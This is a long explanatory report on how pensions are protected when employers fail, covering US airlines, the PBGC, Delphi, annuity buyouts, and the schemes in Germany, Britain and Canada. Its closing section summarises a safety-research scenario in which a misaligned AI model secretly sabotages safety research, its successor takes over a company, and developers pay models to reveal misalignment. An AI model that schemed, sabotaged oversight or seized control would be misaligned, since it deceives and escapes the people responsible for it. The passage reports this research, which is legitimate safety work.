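| Shortfall | $676 million | $341 million |
| Years to pay | 7 | 17 |
| Yearly payment | $121 million | $40 million |

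The airline's payment falls by two-thirds, although it owes the same pensions. If the fund earns less than 8.85 percent, the shortfall will shrink more slowly than planned, and the airline must pay more in later years. Congress gave the PBGC some protection against that risk. If an airline used the 17-year schedule and its plan ended within ten years, the PBGC would generally calculate the guarantee as though the plan had ended when the schedule began.

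Northwest froze its plans and kept all of them. Delta froze and kept the plan for its flight attendants and ground workers but ended its pilots' plan in 2006. Delta's pilots could take half of their pension as a lump sum when they retired, and many retired early for fear of losing that option. Lump-sum payments can use up the cash in a fund that is already short, and giving the airline more time to make up the shortfall does little to prevent this.

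American stayed out of bankruptcy until November 2011. Early in 2012 it said it wanted to end all four of its pension plans, which covered about 130,000 people. The PBGC publicly objected that American had not shown it needed to end them. In March the company agreed to freeze the plans for employees other than pilots instead of ending them, and later that year it froze the pilots' plan too. American left bankruptcy in December 2013 through a merger with US Airways, without having ended any of the four plans.

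| Airline | What happened to its plans |
|---|---|
| US Airways | Pilots' plan ended in 2003, the others in 2005 |
| United | All four ended, 2004–2005 |
| Delta | Pilots' plan ended in 2006, the other frozen |
| Northwest | All frozen |
| American | All frozen in 2012 |

### Necessity and competitive advantage

United's rivals complained that it had gained an unfair advantage. United had avoided $4.4 billion in contributions over six years in exchange for securities worth about $1.6 billion and the cost of new, cheaper retirement plans. Executives at other legacy airlines warned that they might have to end their own pension plans to compete.

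GAO found no clear evidence that bankrupt airlines harm their competitors. A 1995 study it reviewed found that airlines tend to cut fares somewhat before they enter bankruptcy, but that their rivals don't match the cuts or lose passengers. Another, from 2000, covered 51 bankrupt companies, including five airlines, and found that rivals' profits recovered after the weak company filed. Both studies came out before United and US Airways shed their pensions and measured the effects of bankruptcy in general, so they cannot show whether dropping $9.8 billion of unfunded pensions gives an airline an advantage.

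According to GAO, pensions cost the legacy airlines about 0.4 cents for each seat they flew one mile. Hecker (2005), in *Commercial Aviation*, put the total cost gap between legacy and low-cost airlines at 2.7 cents in 2004. An airline that dropped its pensions could therefore close at most 15 percent of the gap, and less if it set up replacement plans. Dropping pensions could not bring United's costs down to JetBlue's, but it gave United a real advantage over Delta and Northwest, which had similar costs and still had their plans.

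Bankruptcy was also an expensive way to shed pension obligations. United had spent nearly $260 million on legal fees by June 2005, and bankruptcy normally wipes out a company's shareholders. Of 148 Chapter 11 filings by airlines since 1978, GAO counted only 18 in which the airline was still operating. An otherwise healthy airline would have been reckless to file just to get rid of its pensions. But an airline already in bankruptcy for other reasons faced most of these costs anyway, and ending its pension plans added little to them.

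The strongest support for the claim of necessity is the airlines' shortage of cash. The legacy airlines that still had pension plans began 2005 with a combined total of just under $10 billion in cash and owed more than $15 billion that year in debt payments, leases and pension contributions. A lender considering United in early 2005 had to assume that the airline would owe its pension plans $1.3 billion within the year.

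But much of that pressure came from the payment schedule, which Congress soon changed. United's reported pension shortfall at the end of 2004 was a little over 40 percent of its yearly revenue. Northwest's was about 35 percent, and Northwest kept all its plans once it could freeze them and pay over 17 years. With the same terms in early 2005, United might have kept at least the three plans that the PBGC had thought affordable in December 2004. But the law that offered those terms passed six months after United left bankruptcy, and United could not have known it was coming. United was therefore probably honest when it said it had to end its plans, but this was true only under the funding rules of the time.

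American had no such excuse in 2012, because the longer schedules were already law. It first proposed to end all its pension plans, then kept them when the PBGC resisted. A company in Chapter 11 has good reason to overstate how much it needs to cut, and a court that hears mainly from the company and its lenders may find the claim hard to test.

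## 2006–2026: stricter funding, federal rescue and transfer to private insurers

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 gave airlines extra time to fund their pensions but was much stricter with most other employers. Congress passed it after plans at United and Bethlehem Steel turned out to hold less than half of what they owed, despite having looked well funded on the official measure.

### What the 2006 act changed

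Under the act, an employer must aim to hold assets equal to the full present value of the pensions its workers have earned, and must pay off any shortfall within seven years. The act based the interest rate for these calculations on corporate bond yields, and it cut the maximum difference between the official value of a plan's assets and their market value from 20 percent to 10 percent.

Credits for past contributions now shrink when a plan's investments lose money, and an employer cannot use them if its plan is less than 80 percent funded. Under these rules, Bethlehem would probably have lost the use of its $711 million credit by the end of 2001, when it most needed to put cash into the plan.

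The act also limits what a weak plan can promise or pay out:

| Funded share | Limits on the plan |
|---|---|
| Below 80% | No benefit increases unless the employer pays for them immediately, and no lump sum for more than half of a pension |
| Below 60% | No lump sums or shutdown benefits, and workers stop earning further pension |

A bankrupt employer's pension plan cannot pay lump sums unless the plan is fully funded. That rule would have stopped the run on the Delta pilots' plan once the airline had filed for bankruptcy. The limits protect the money in the fund, but workers stop earning new benefits when their plan is less than 60 percent funded, so they lose part of their future pension because their employer contributed too little.

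The 2006 act also required the PBGC to calculate its guarantee as of the date of the bankruptcy filing. Under that rule, the PBGC would not have guaranteed the pension that United's pilots earned in the two years between the airline's filing and the end of their plan.

A company that drops its pension plan in bankruptcy and then reorganises has to pay a termination premium of $1,250 per member a year for three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) traces the premium to a budget law enacted a few months before the 2006 act made it permanent. Payments start after the company leaves bankruptcy, so it can't shed the charge along with its old debts. For United's 121,500 members, the premium would have come to about $456 million, roughly a tenth of the pension contributions that United avoided.

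The termination premium raised only $4 million in fiscal 2024 and less than $500,000 in fiscal 2025. Few large employers have tried to drop their plans recently. The premium may have deterred some companies, but the receipts alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

### Longer schedules again

The new funding rules took effect in 2008, just as share prices collapsed. The large company plans that the consultancy WTW tracks were 77 percent funded at the end of that year (*Funded status of largest US corporate pension plans now well over 100%*, 2026). The seven-year schedule therefore required much larger contributions during a recession.

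Congress repeatedly relaxed the funding rules. A 2010 law let employers spread some of their losses over 15 years. In 2012 Congress let them calculate their pension debts with interest rates based on a 25-year average. Those rates were well above yields at the time, which made the debts look smaller. Congress extended that relief several times, and in 2021 it gave all single-employer plans 15 years to pay off a shortfall.

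For a $100 million shortfall at 5 percent interest, the seven-year schedule requires payments of about $17.3 million a year. The 15-year schedule requires $9.6 million a year, and the employer still owes about $62 million after seven years. If the employer fails then, its workers and the PBGC bear the loss.

There was a good argument for some relief, because large contributions in a recession can bankrupt an employer that would otherwise recover. But in 2012 Congress also wanted money for a highway bill, and smaller pension contributions raised tax revenue because the contributions are tax-deductible.

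WTW estimates that its group of plans was 104 percent funded at the end of 2025. It attributes that year's improvement mainly to strong markets, and warns that improving has been harder for underfunded plans than for well-funded ones. The longer schedules worked out well for most employers partly because share prices rose.

### How the PBGC's deficit became a surplus

The PBGC's single-employer programme had a surplus of $9.7 billion in 2000 and was in deficit from 2002 to 2017. These are the Congressional Research Service figures, in billions of dollars, for fiscal years that end in September:

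| Fiscal year | Assets | Liabilities | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77.5 | 99.1 | −21.6 |
| 2012 | 83.0 | 112.1 | −29.1 |
| 2017 | 106.2 | 117.1 | −10.9 |
| 2018 | 109.9 | 107.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 150.7 | 119.8 | 30.9 |
| 2022 | 124.4 | 87.8 | 36.6 |
| 2025 | 152.3 | 90.0 | 62.2 |

Higher premiums account for a large part of the change. Between 2012 and 2026, the basic premium rose from $35 to $111 per member, and the charge for underfunding rose from $9 to $52 per $1,000 of shortfall. Premium income rose only 56 percent between 2012 and 2025, presumably because plans had fewer members and smaller shortfalls. Still, premiums brought in $4.1 billion in fiscal 2025, about half of that year's $8.1 billion improvement.

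Investment returns also helped a great deal. The PBGC had no investment loss in any year from 2009 to 2021.

Interest rates probably mattered less to the PBGC's finances than the fall in its liabilities suggests. When rates rose sharply in 2022, the present value of the pensions it owed fell, and its liabilities dropped by $32 billion. But its bonds also lost value, and its assets fell by $26.3 billion. Its policy is to keep 85 percent of its investments in bonds and similar assets that move with its liabilities, so the effects of a rate change largely cancel out.

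Fewer plans have failed, too. The PBGC took over 193 in 2009 but only 13 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Recent failures have also been smaller. The two Sears plans that the PBGC took over in 2019 were short by about $1.4 billion, compared with $9.8 billion at United.

The actuarial firm Milliman (2026) reports that the PBGC published its latest annual report, for fiscal 2025, in January 2026 and expects the surplus to grow significantly over the next ten years. None of the PBGC's ten-year projections shows the single-employer programme running out of money.

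### What employers pay now, and why many leave

For 2026, PBGC's *Premium rates* lists the $111 basic premium and the $52 charge, capped at $751 per member. Congress removed an earlier cap on this charge in 1994 and brought one back in 2012. A 2022 law froze the rate at $52, according to Chief Investment Officer's *PBGC Unveils 2026 Premiums With Modest Adjustments* (2025).

An employer reaches the cap when its shortfall is about $14,400 per member. Bethlehem Steel, which was short by $45,000 per member, paid about $1.8 million in premiums in 2001. At these rates, if the official measure recognised its full shortfall, it would owe about $82 million a year with the cap and $234 million without it. The larger bill might itself have bankrupted a company in that condition.

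Some employers' groups want Congress to reduce or abolish premiums, and the American Academy of Actuaries has suggested that Congress reconsider their structure. A moderate cut looks affordable, because the present surplus equals more than two-thirds of the programme's liabilities, and the PBGC found that the surplus would survive a simulated crash in share prices combined with many more bankruptcies. The surplus of 2000 disappeared within two years, however, which is a reason for caution. Federal budget rules would also count a cut as extra spending, which makes it harder to pass.

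Meanwhile, the number of employers paying these premiums has fallen. The PBGC insured about 112,000 single-employer plans in 1985 and about 22,200 in 2025, with 18.4 million members. Most of the plans that disappeared paid everyone in full. In 2024, employers filed to close 1,778 fully funded plans.

### Plans that many employers share

A multi-employer plan covers workers at many companies under union contracts, often in one industry such as trucking or construction. Workers can move between these companies and keep building the same pension. But when one company fails, the others have to cover the cost of its retirees. A shrinking industry then has the same trouble paying that the coal companies had with their health funds.

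An employer that leaves a multi-employer plan must pay a share of its shortfall, which depends heavily on the interest rate the plan assumes. Suppose a plan holds $1 billion and owes $100 million a year for 30 years. At 7.5 percent it is short by about $181 million, and at 6.5 percent by about $306 million. These two rates were in dispute in *M&K Employee Solutions v. Trustees of the IAM National Pension Fund*, where the U.S. Supreme Court let the plan use 6.5 percent even though its actuary adopted that rate after the date for measuring the shortfall (Mondaq's *Benefits Counselor*, 2026). The ruling makes leaving more expensive for solvent employers but does little to recover money from bankrupt ones.

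The PBGC's insurance for these plans is also much weaker. The PBGC waits until a plan runs out of money, then lends it enough to pay the guaranteed benefits, with little expectation of repayment, instead of taking the plan over. The guarantee for someone with 30 years of service is at most $12,870 a year, and it doesn't rise with wages. A truck driver with 30 years of service and a $36,000 annual pension would lose almost two-thirds of it.

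By 2017 even that guarantee was doubtful. The multi-employer programme had $2.3 billion in assets and $67.3 billion in liabilities, mostly because the PBGC expected several very large plans to fail. It estimated that the programme would run out of money around 2026.

Congress first let plans cut pensions. Under a 2014 law, the trustees of a plan heading for insolvency could do so, even for people already retired, if the Treasury agreed that the cuts would save the plan. They could not reduce anyone's pension below 110 percent of the guarantee, and they had to spare people aged 80 or over and those on disability pensions. With 30 years of service, the truck driver could have kept as little as $14,157 a year.

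Supporters of such cuts argued that a smaller reduction now could prevent a much larger one later. Many retirees saw the cuts as breaking the most basic promise of a pension, since federal law had generally protected benefits that workers had already earned. In 2016 the Treasury rejected the proposal from the largest troubled plan, the Central States fund for Teamsters union members, and the fund continued towards insolvency.

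In 2021 Congress had taxpayers pay instead, through the American Rescue Plan Act, which offered eligible plans enough money to pay full benefits until 2051 without requiring repayment. The PBGC had paid out about $73.9 billion by September 2025. By May 15, 2026, it had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans with 1.8 million members, or around $43,000 per member. Central States alone received about $35.8 billion.

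The rescue turned the multi-employer programme's 2020 deficit of $63.7 billion into a small surplus within a year, because the PBGC no longer expected most of the weak plans to need its loans. The programme lasts beyond 2064 in two-thirds of the PBGC's projections, but runs out of money in 2039 in the worst one.

Virginia Foxx, a Republican congresswoman from North Carolina, co-signed a letter in 2021 that called the rescue a "taxpayer-funded bailout". One objection is that the rescue rewards employers and unions that promised more than they funded, and may encourage others to expect a rescue too. But most of the people facing cuts had no control over their plan's funding, and many were too old to make up the loss. A premium high enough to cover these failures might also have driven the remaining healthy employers out of the plans.

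Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program* reports that 22 terminated pension plans accused the PBGC of unlawfully withholding $450 million from them.

### Delphi's salaried retirees

Delphi, the former General Motors (GM) parts division, entered bankruptcy in 2005. In the summer of 2009, soon after GM filed for bankruptcy, Delphi agreed with the PBGC to end its pension plans.

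The guarantee limits reduced the pensions of 14,500 people in the plan for hourly workers, but GM made up the difference for most of them under agreements with their unions. Another 5,700 people in the salaried plan lost part of their pensions, and GM gave them nothing extra. News reports often give a higher number for the salaried plan. WVXU's *'Now we're close'* (2026), for example, reports that some 20,000 salaried retirees had their pensions cut by as much as 70 percent. The whole plan had 19,800 members, and fewer than a third of them lost anything, according to the PBGC's figures.

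The retirees sued the PBGC, arguing that it could not lawfully end their plan without a court hearing. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit ruled that ERISA lets the agency end a plan by agreement with the plan's administrator, in this case Delphi. It also rejected the retirees' claim that the termination deprived them of property without due process. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2022.

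The retirees' remaining option was Congress. In 2022, the House passed a bill to restore their pensions, but the Senate did not act on it. WHIO-TV's *Bill reintroduced in attempt to restore Delphi salaried retirees pensions* (2025) describes a later version, the Susan Muffley Act of 2025, which would pay retirees a lump sum for the benefits they had missed, with 6 percent interest.

*Trump asks Congress for $1 billion to boost pensions of former GM* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the White House made the request in June 2026. If all the money went to the 5,700, it would average about $175,000 each. In July, Foxx, who now chairs the House Rules Committee, blocked an amendment to help the retirees, according to The Vindicator's *Amendment meant to help Delphi pensioners rejected* (2026). On October 3, President Trump promised at an Ohio rally to "get your benefits back." Two days later, WVXU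 reported that supporters were reconciling House and Senate bills. Congress had not yet restored the pensions.

The retirees can fairly complain that GM, which survived with federal money, protected union members but not them from the same plan failure. But their losses were not unusual. A 2019 PBGC study covered 1.14 million people in 500 failed plans, and 84 percent of them received their full pension. The other 187,000 lost an average of 24 percent. Those who lost money included 17,200 people at Bethlehem and 35,500 in LTV's hourly plan. Congress has proposed nothing similar for either group.

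The study also shows that about 70 percent of United's pilots and ground employees took a cut. In 2012 the PBGC said that most United members would receive everything. Given those cuts, that can be correct only if roughly two-thirds of the flight attendants and managers lost nothing.

### Moving pensions to life insurers

A solvent employer can also get rid of a pension debt by paying a life insurer to take over the pensions. The insurer issues annuities, and the retirees leave the employer's plan. GM did this for about 110,000 salaried retirees in 2012.

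Employers make these transfers partly to avoid premiums. For a pension of only $50 a month, the $111 annual premium adds more than 18 percent to the cost. Over 20 years at 5 percent interest, the premiums have a present value of about $1,400, even if the rate never rises again. Employers also no longer have to worry about how long their retirees live or how the fund's investments perform.

The retirees lose the PBGC's guarantee. In a 2026 opinion letter, the PBGC noted that annuity purchases tend to reduce its risk for this reason, according to Mondaq's *PBGC Clarifies Reportable Event Status For Annuity Buyouts*.

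The main protection is then the insurer's own reserves and capital, which state regulators supervise. If the insurer fails, state guaranty associations cover annuities up to a limit, which in most states is at least $250,000 in present value per person. At the 5 percent rate and 20-year payment period used earlier, $250,000 covers a pension of about $1,650 a month, while the PBGC would guarantee a 65-year-old up to $7,789.77 a month. The associations keep no large fund and mostly collect the money from surviving insurers after a failure.

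A transfer can still make a retiree safer. An insurer normally requires full payment for the pensions before it takes them on, whereas a company can run an underfunded plan for years. A retiree with a small pension and a struggling former employer may be better off with a strong insurer, but someone with a large pension from a sound company may not be.

The usual cautionary example is Executive Life, a California insurer that had invested heavily in risky "junk" bonds. State regulators seized it in April 1991 and at first let it pay its annuity holders only 70 percent of what it owed them. Those holders included retirees of Pacific Lumber, whose new owner had ended an overfunded pension plan, bought annuities from Executive Life and kept more than $50 million in surplus. Buying cheaper annuities let the company keep more of the surplus. The PBGC maintained that it did not insure the annuities.

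In 1994 Congress gave people whose pensions had been transferred to an insurer a clearer right to sue those who had chosen the insurer. The following year the Department of Labor told plan managers that they should generally buy the safest annuity available. This standard leaves much to judgment, since managers may reasonably disagree about which of several solvent insurers is safest.

Since March 2024, retirees have filed a series of lawsuits based on that standard. Several concern Athene, an insurer that took over pensions from AT&T, Lockheed Martin and Alcoa and is owned by the investment firm Apollo. The retirees argue that Athene holds riskier assets than traditional insurers and relies too much on related companies in Bermuda. The employers reply that Athene has paid everyone in full.

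The retirees' main difficulty is showing that they have already been harmed. In 2020, the Supreme Court held in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* that retirees who were still receiving their full pensions could not sue over mismanagement of their plan. Federal judges disagreed in March 2025 about whether retirees could sue over annuity purchases. A judge in Maryland let the case against Lockheed continue, accepting that a greater risk of default could make a pension worth less today. Another judge, in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case against Alcoa because the feared losses were too speculative. Lockheed took the question to a federal appeals court.

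Retirees who must wait for a missed payment before suing can sue only when the insurer is already failing. But allowing every suit over a possible future default would make any transfer risky for the employer, even one to the strongest insurer. A court could instead ask whether the insurer was measurably weaker than others available at the time, for example by comparing the market prices of their debt.

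## 1974–2026: how Germany, Britain and Canada protect pensions when employers fail

Germany passed its company pension law in 1974, the same year as ERISA, but it lets employers keep pension money in the business, while American employers must put it in a separate trust. Britain created a pension insurer in 2005 and gave its pensions regulator wider powers against a failing company's owners than the PBGC has. Canada has no national insurer, but from April 2027 pension shortfalls will rank ahead of bank loans.

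### Germany: insurance without a pension fund

A German employer can promise a pension directly, record the debt on its own balance sheet and spend the money as it likes until the pension falls due. The funded share f in the earlier formula, f + (1 − f) × c, can therefore be zero. Without insurance, a retiree would then recover only what unsecured creditors receive.

The insurance comes from the Pensions-Sicherungs-Verein (PSVaG), a mutual association that employers with such promises must join. When an employer becomes insolvent, PSVaG takes over pensions already in payment and those that have vested by law. According to *Was ist PSVaG?* (2025), a fact sheet from the insurer Volkswohl Bund, PSVaG also covers promises made through support funds and pension funds, and some insurance policies that the employer can revoke or has borrowed against. The maximum monthly pension is three times a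 national reference wage, or a little over €11,000 in 2025, so few people lose anything to the cap.

The PSVaG does not try to estimate future claims and charge for them in advance. By law, each year's costs determine that year's levy, as PSVaG's *Mitteilung zur Festsetzung des Beitragssatzes für 2025* (2025) explains. Roughly,

levy rate = (cost of the year's failures − investment income and reserves used) ÷ total pensions insured

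PSVaG set the 2025 rate at €1.20 for every €1,000 of insured pensions (PSVaG 2025). An employer with €100 million of pension promises paid €120,000, and all members together paid about €482 million.

Under this system the insurer cannot build up a large deficit, as the PBGC did when Congress kept its premium too low. But the levy is highest when many companies fail at once, which is also when the surviving companies are least able to pay.

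That happened in 2009, when the failures included Arcandor, the retail group that owned the Karstadt department stores, and the levy rose from 1.8 to 14.2 per mille. An employer with €100 million of promises owed €1.42 million, compared with €180,000 the year before. The PSVaG spread the cost, using a power it had gained in 2006. According to its *Informationen zur Beitragsverteilung*, it charged 8.2 per mille first and divided the rest over 2010 to 2013. It based the later instalments on what each employer had promised in 2009, so an employer could not reduce them by moving its pensions to a different kind of plan.

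Some employers sued, arguing that the levy was too high and that the PSVaG should have drawn on its reserve fund. In March 2014 Germany's highest administrative court upheld both the levy and the instalments, according to *50 Jahre Insolvenzsicherung der betrieblichen Altersversorgung* (2025).

The levy does little to discourage risk. Companies pay the same rate whether they are strong or close to bankruptcy, and whether or not they have put money in trust behind their direct promises. Employers that use a separate, regulated pension fund pay less, because the levy applies to only a fifth of their promises. The law also excludes from protection any benefit increases made in the last two years before an insolvency, a simpler rule than the American five-year phase-in.

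Even so, claims show no sign of growing out of control. The levy has averaged 2.5 per mille since the PSVaG started in 1975, but only 1.7 over the last ten years, according to PSVaG's *Pressemitteilung Jahresabschluss 2025* (2026). The levy would probably have risen if insurance had made German employers reckless, although a long period with few large bankruptcies could have hidden the effect.

Claims are rising again in 2026. PSVaG (2026) reported in June that the number of pensions it had to protect was up about 40 percent from a year earlier, to more than 28,000. It expected a levy above 1.2 per mille but below the long-run average, unless a very large employer failed. PSVaG's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026) reports that the association had €412 million left over from 2025 to reduce the bill, because several bankruptcies expected that year did not open in time. With about 107,000 members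 across the economy, the association can absorb the decline of one industry far more easily than the American coal companies could.

### Britain: from Allied Steel and Wire to the Pension Protection Fund

Allied Steel and Wire, a steelmaker based in Cardiff, failed in 2002 with too little money in its pension schemes. As at Studebaker, people who had already retired were paid first, and workers who had paid in for decades shared what was left. Former employees, two of whom stood to receive only 20 and 49 percent of their pensions, took the British government to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2007 that Britain had not protected them adequately.

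By then Parliament had created the Pension Protection Fund (PPF), which opened in April 2005 but did not cover earlier failures. The Treasury pays for a separate Financial Assistance Scheme to cover those. That scheme had 135,746 members in March 2026, according to the PPF's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

When an employer becomes insolvent and its pension scheme cannot afford the PPF's level of benefits, the PPF takes over the scheme's assets and pays the members itself. Members who have reached the scheme's retirement age, or who retired early through ill health, receive 100 percent of the pension due at that point. Everyone else receives 90 percent. If the retirement age is 65, a worker of 64 with a pension of £1,000 a month is therefore promised £900. At South Bend, workers below the age limit lost about 85 percent of their pensions.

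The PPF originally also capped what younger members could receive. Grenville Hampshire had retired early on a large pension, and the cap and other PPF rules would have cut its value by about two-thirds. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled in his case that each person must receive at least half the value of the pension they had earned. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal struck down the cap as unlawful age discrimination. In the United States, Frank, from the earlier example, would still face a lower cap because he retired at 60 instead of 65.

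Inflation has cost many members more than the 10 percent cut. Until now the PPF has paid no increases on pensions earned before April 1997. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, after 20 years a pension fixed at £10,000 will buy what £6,100 buys today. The Pension Schemes Act 2026 allows increases of up to 2.5 percent a year on these pensions if the original scheme had promised them. More than 250,000 members of the PPF and the Financial Assistance Scheme should benefit. The increases start in January 2027, and members are still campaigning for back payments, according to Pensions Expert.

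The PPF can afford its share. In March 2026 it had £31.5 billion in assets against £16.4 billion in liabilities to its current members, which left reserves of £15.1 billion. The new increases would have reduced those reserves by £1.4 billion.

For its first 20 years the PPF also charged pension schemes a yearly levy, which was higher for underfunded schemes and for those whose employers looked likely to fail. The levy raised £104 million in 2024/25, and ordinary schemes have paid nothing since. The PPF had hesitated to cut the levy to zero because the old law limited how fast it could raise it, so it might not have been able to restart it. The 2026 act removed that difficulty. But a zero levy doesn't charge schemes more when their employers are weak, and it no longer gives anyone a reason to fund a scheme better.

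### BHS and the power to pursue owners

With no levy, Britain relies more on the Pensions Regulator, which supervises how employers fund their schemes. It can order people or companies connected with an employer to pay into a pension scheme if their actions seriously harmed it, or if a main purpose of those actions was to avoid a pension debt. It can also require related companies to support a scheme whose employer has too few resources, even if those companies did nothing wrong.

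The best-known use of these powers involved BHS, a department store chain. Sir Philip Green's family company sold it for £1 in March 2015 to buyers with no experience of running a large retailer. BHS collapsed 13 months later. Its two pension schemes had about 19,000 members and were £571 million short of what an insurer would have charged to take on the pensions.

The regulator started proceedings against Green, and in February 2017 he agreed to pay up to £363 million. Most of the money went into a new scheme that offered members the same starting pension BHS had promised, but with smaller annual increases than before. Most members did better than they would have in the PPF, which also avoided a large claim.

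BHS resembles Wisconsin Steel, the mill that International Harvester sold to a weak buyer. But American group liability generally does not extend to individual shareholders, and after a sale it depends on the seller's purpose. The British regulator can pursue individuals, and it can act on the harm done to the scheme as well as on the seller's purpose. No tribunal decided the case, so it is unknown how much Green would have paid without a settlement. He was also under heavy public pressure, and a regulator might get much less from a little-known owner.

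These powers are worth little if the related companies are insolvent too. When the Canadian telecoms company Nortel collapsed in 2009, the regulator tried to make other companies in the group support its British pension scheme. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the resulting debt was an ordinary unsecured claim.

### Canada: Nortel, Sears and a higher rank for pensions

Nortel's Canadian retirees were also unsecured creditors. Many outside Ontario had their monthly pensions cut by more than a third, and the company's health and disability benefits ended in December 2010. The sale of Nortel's businesses and patents raised about US$7.3 billion, but its Canadian, American and European creditors fought over the money until 2017. The retirees recovered part of what they had lost, though some died before the money arrived.

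Sears Canada, a department store chain, entered insolvency proceedings in June 2017 and had closed its last stores by early 2018. Its pension plan was short by more than C$200 million, and in August 2018 the plan's administrator cut payments by 30 percent. In 2013 the company had paid its shareholders a dividend of C$509 million, which would have covered the shortfall. The administrator later joined other creditors in suing over the dividend. Canada had no regulator that could simply order the shareholders to contribute, as Britain's might have.

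Such losses are rare. Blakes' *New Protections for Pensions in Insolvency Proceedings* counts ten insolvencies between 2009 and 2022 that reduced pensions, affecting about 50,000 people, or 1 percent of members of defined-benefit plans.

Ontario residents at Nortel and Sears had some protection from the province's Pension Benefits Guarantee Fund, created in 1980. It covers people who worked in Ontario, and no other province has a similar fund. *Pension Benefits Guarantee Fund (PBGF)*, a guide by FSRA, the regulator that runs the fund, gives the example of a retiree who is owed $1,400 a month by a plan that can pay 70 percent. The plan pays $980 and the fund adds the other $420. A colleague who had worked in Montreal would receive only the $980.

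Ontario's Pension Benefits Guarantee Fund guaranteed $1,000 a month until 2017 and $1,500 after that. In April 2026 the province doubled the limit to $3,000 for plans that wind up on or after March 26, 2026. The fund had $1.42 billion at the end of March, against total shortfalls of $739 million in the plans it covers, according to FSRA's *Pension Benefits Guarantee Fund (PBGF) Report* (2026). Claims average $29 million a year. But the fund can pay only while it has money, and in 2010, with Nortel's claim approaching, the province had to give it $500 million.

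For the rest of the country, Parliament changed the order in which a failed employer's creditors are paid. Contributions deducted from workers' wages and the employer's unpaid contributions for current service already ranked ahead of secured lenders, according to Osler's *Bill C-228* (2023). The Parliament of Canada's *Pension Protection Act* (2023) extends this priority to missed catch-up payments and any remaining shortfall in full. The act became law on April 27, 2023, but the new ranking applies to employers that already had a plan only from April 27, 2027, so it does not yet protect members of most existing plans. The act's official summary also mentions group insurance, but its operative sections give priority only to pension shortfalls, not to retirees' health cover.

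Suppose a failed company's assets sell for $100 million. A bank is owed $80 million on a loan secured on all of them, and the pension plan is $30 million short.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $80 million | $70 million |
| Pension plan | A share of the remaining $20 million | $30 million |
| Other creditors | The rest of the $20 million | Nothing |

The example ignores insolvency costs and other priority claims. The pension plan recovers everything, and the bank loses one-eighth of its loan. If the bank thinks the company has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, it needs about a quarter of a percentage point more in interest, or $200,000 a year, to cover that loss. Ippolito's similar proposal for the United States covered only the first 75 percent of each pension promise, whereas Canada protects the whole shortfall.

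### What lenders say, and the evidence so far

Lenders object more to the uncertainty than to the average cost. A pension shortfall changes with share prices and interest rates, so a bank making a five-year loan cannot know how much pension debt will rank ahead of its loan. Bright, Seller and colleagues at the law firm Bennett Jones warned that companies with defined benefit plans might pay more to borrow or be unable to borrow at all. Hicks Morley's *Bill C-228 Offering Pension Protection in Bankruptcy Receives Royal Assent* (2023) raised the same concern even for companies whose plans are fully funded when they borrow.

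The early evidence partly supports this objection. In 2026 the rating agency Moody's warned of higher funding costs and possibly lower credit ratings, according to Investment Executive (2026). It found that lenders were already lending less, demanding more security and asking for regular reports on a plan's funding. Some loan agreements forbid the borrower to open a new defined-benefit plan or buy a company that has one. Those terms should make existing pensions safer, but fewer workers will earn a defined-benefit pension in future.

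The same report suggests that the act will have a modest effect on most borrowers. About a third of the riskier private companies that Moody's rates in Canada have an unfunded pension debt, and for most of them it is less than 5 percent of what they owe. Nobody has yet measured a rise in interest rates caused by the act. Companies with large shortfalls will find it harder to reorganise, because a court generally cannot approve their plan unless it pays the pension debt or the parties agree on something else.

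### The three designs and the American one

| | Who covers a shortfall | When the money is collected | What restrains risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Surviving employers | After the failures | Recent increases are excluded |
| Britain | The PPF's reserves, and sometimes former owners | Mostly before, through past levies | Funding rules, the regulator and the 10 percent cut |
| Canada from April 2027 | The failed company's lenders and other creditors, with a guarantee fund in Ontario | At the failure, from the company's assets | Funding rules and lenders' terms |
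| United States | The PBGC, from premiums and investments | Mostly before | Funding rules, the charge for underfunding and limits on the guarantee |

Insuring an unfunded promise costs an American employer far more than a German one. An American employer with a shortfall of $1 million pays the PBGC $52,000 a year, unless the cap applies. A German employer with €1 million of direct promises and no fund paid €1,200 for 2025 and €14,200 for 2009, the worst year on record. The American charge gives employers a reason to fund their plans, but it is also one reason healthy employers close them, and those that leave no longer help pay for later failures. Germany's insurer depends even more on employers staying, because it collects most of its money only after losses occur.

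Canada's approach costs healthy employers almost nothing, but it protects pensions only if the failed company has enough assets to sell. Without insurance, members of Bethlehem Steel's pension plan would have recovered only about 64 percent of their pensions, even if the plan had received the entire $1.5 billion paid for the mills and the banks nothing.

Studebaker's workers, by contrast, would probably have been paid in full under a German direct promise, even with no pension fund, because the company was still solvent.

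## 2024–2026: promises to AI systems and the failure of the company that makes them

AI developers have begun making promises to their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep its old models in storage, and researchers have donated a few thousand dollars to charities that models chose. Some researchers want developers to offer much larger sums, which might not be due for decades. Like Studebaker's pensions, those payments would depend on a company that may not last that long.

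### Why promise an AI system anything

One reason is safety. Researchers call a model misaligned if training has left it with goals its developer did not intend, and a schemer if it also pursues those goals in secret. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris imagine a model in 2028 that does most of an AI company's programming. It is too weak to take over the company, but it quietly sabotages safety research. Later that year the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

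The first model has little reason to warn anyone, because its developer would probably retrain it or shut it down. But it also cannot expect much from its successor, which may have quite different goals. The three researchers think it might therefore accept payment for demonstrating its own misalignment, pointing out security holes or doing its work honestly. Peter Salib, a law professor, makes a similar argument about systems that have no lawful way to pursue their goals: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

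The other reason is concern for the model itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status," and that the company says it does not want to overstate or dismiss this possibility.

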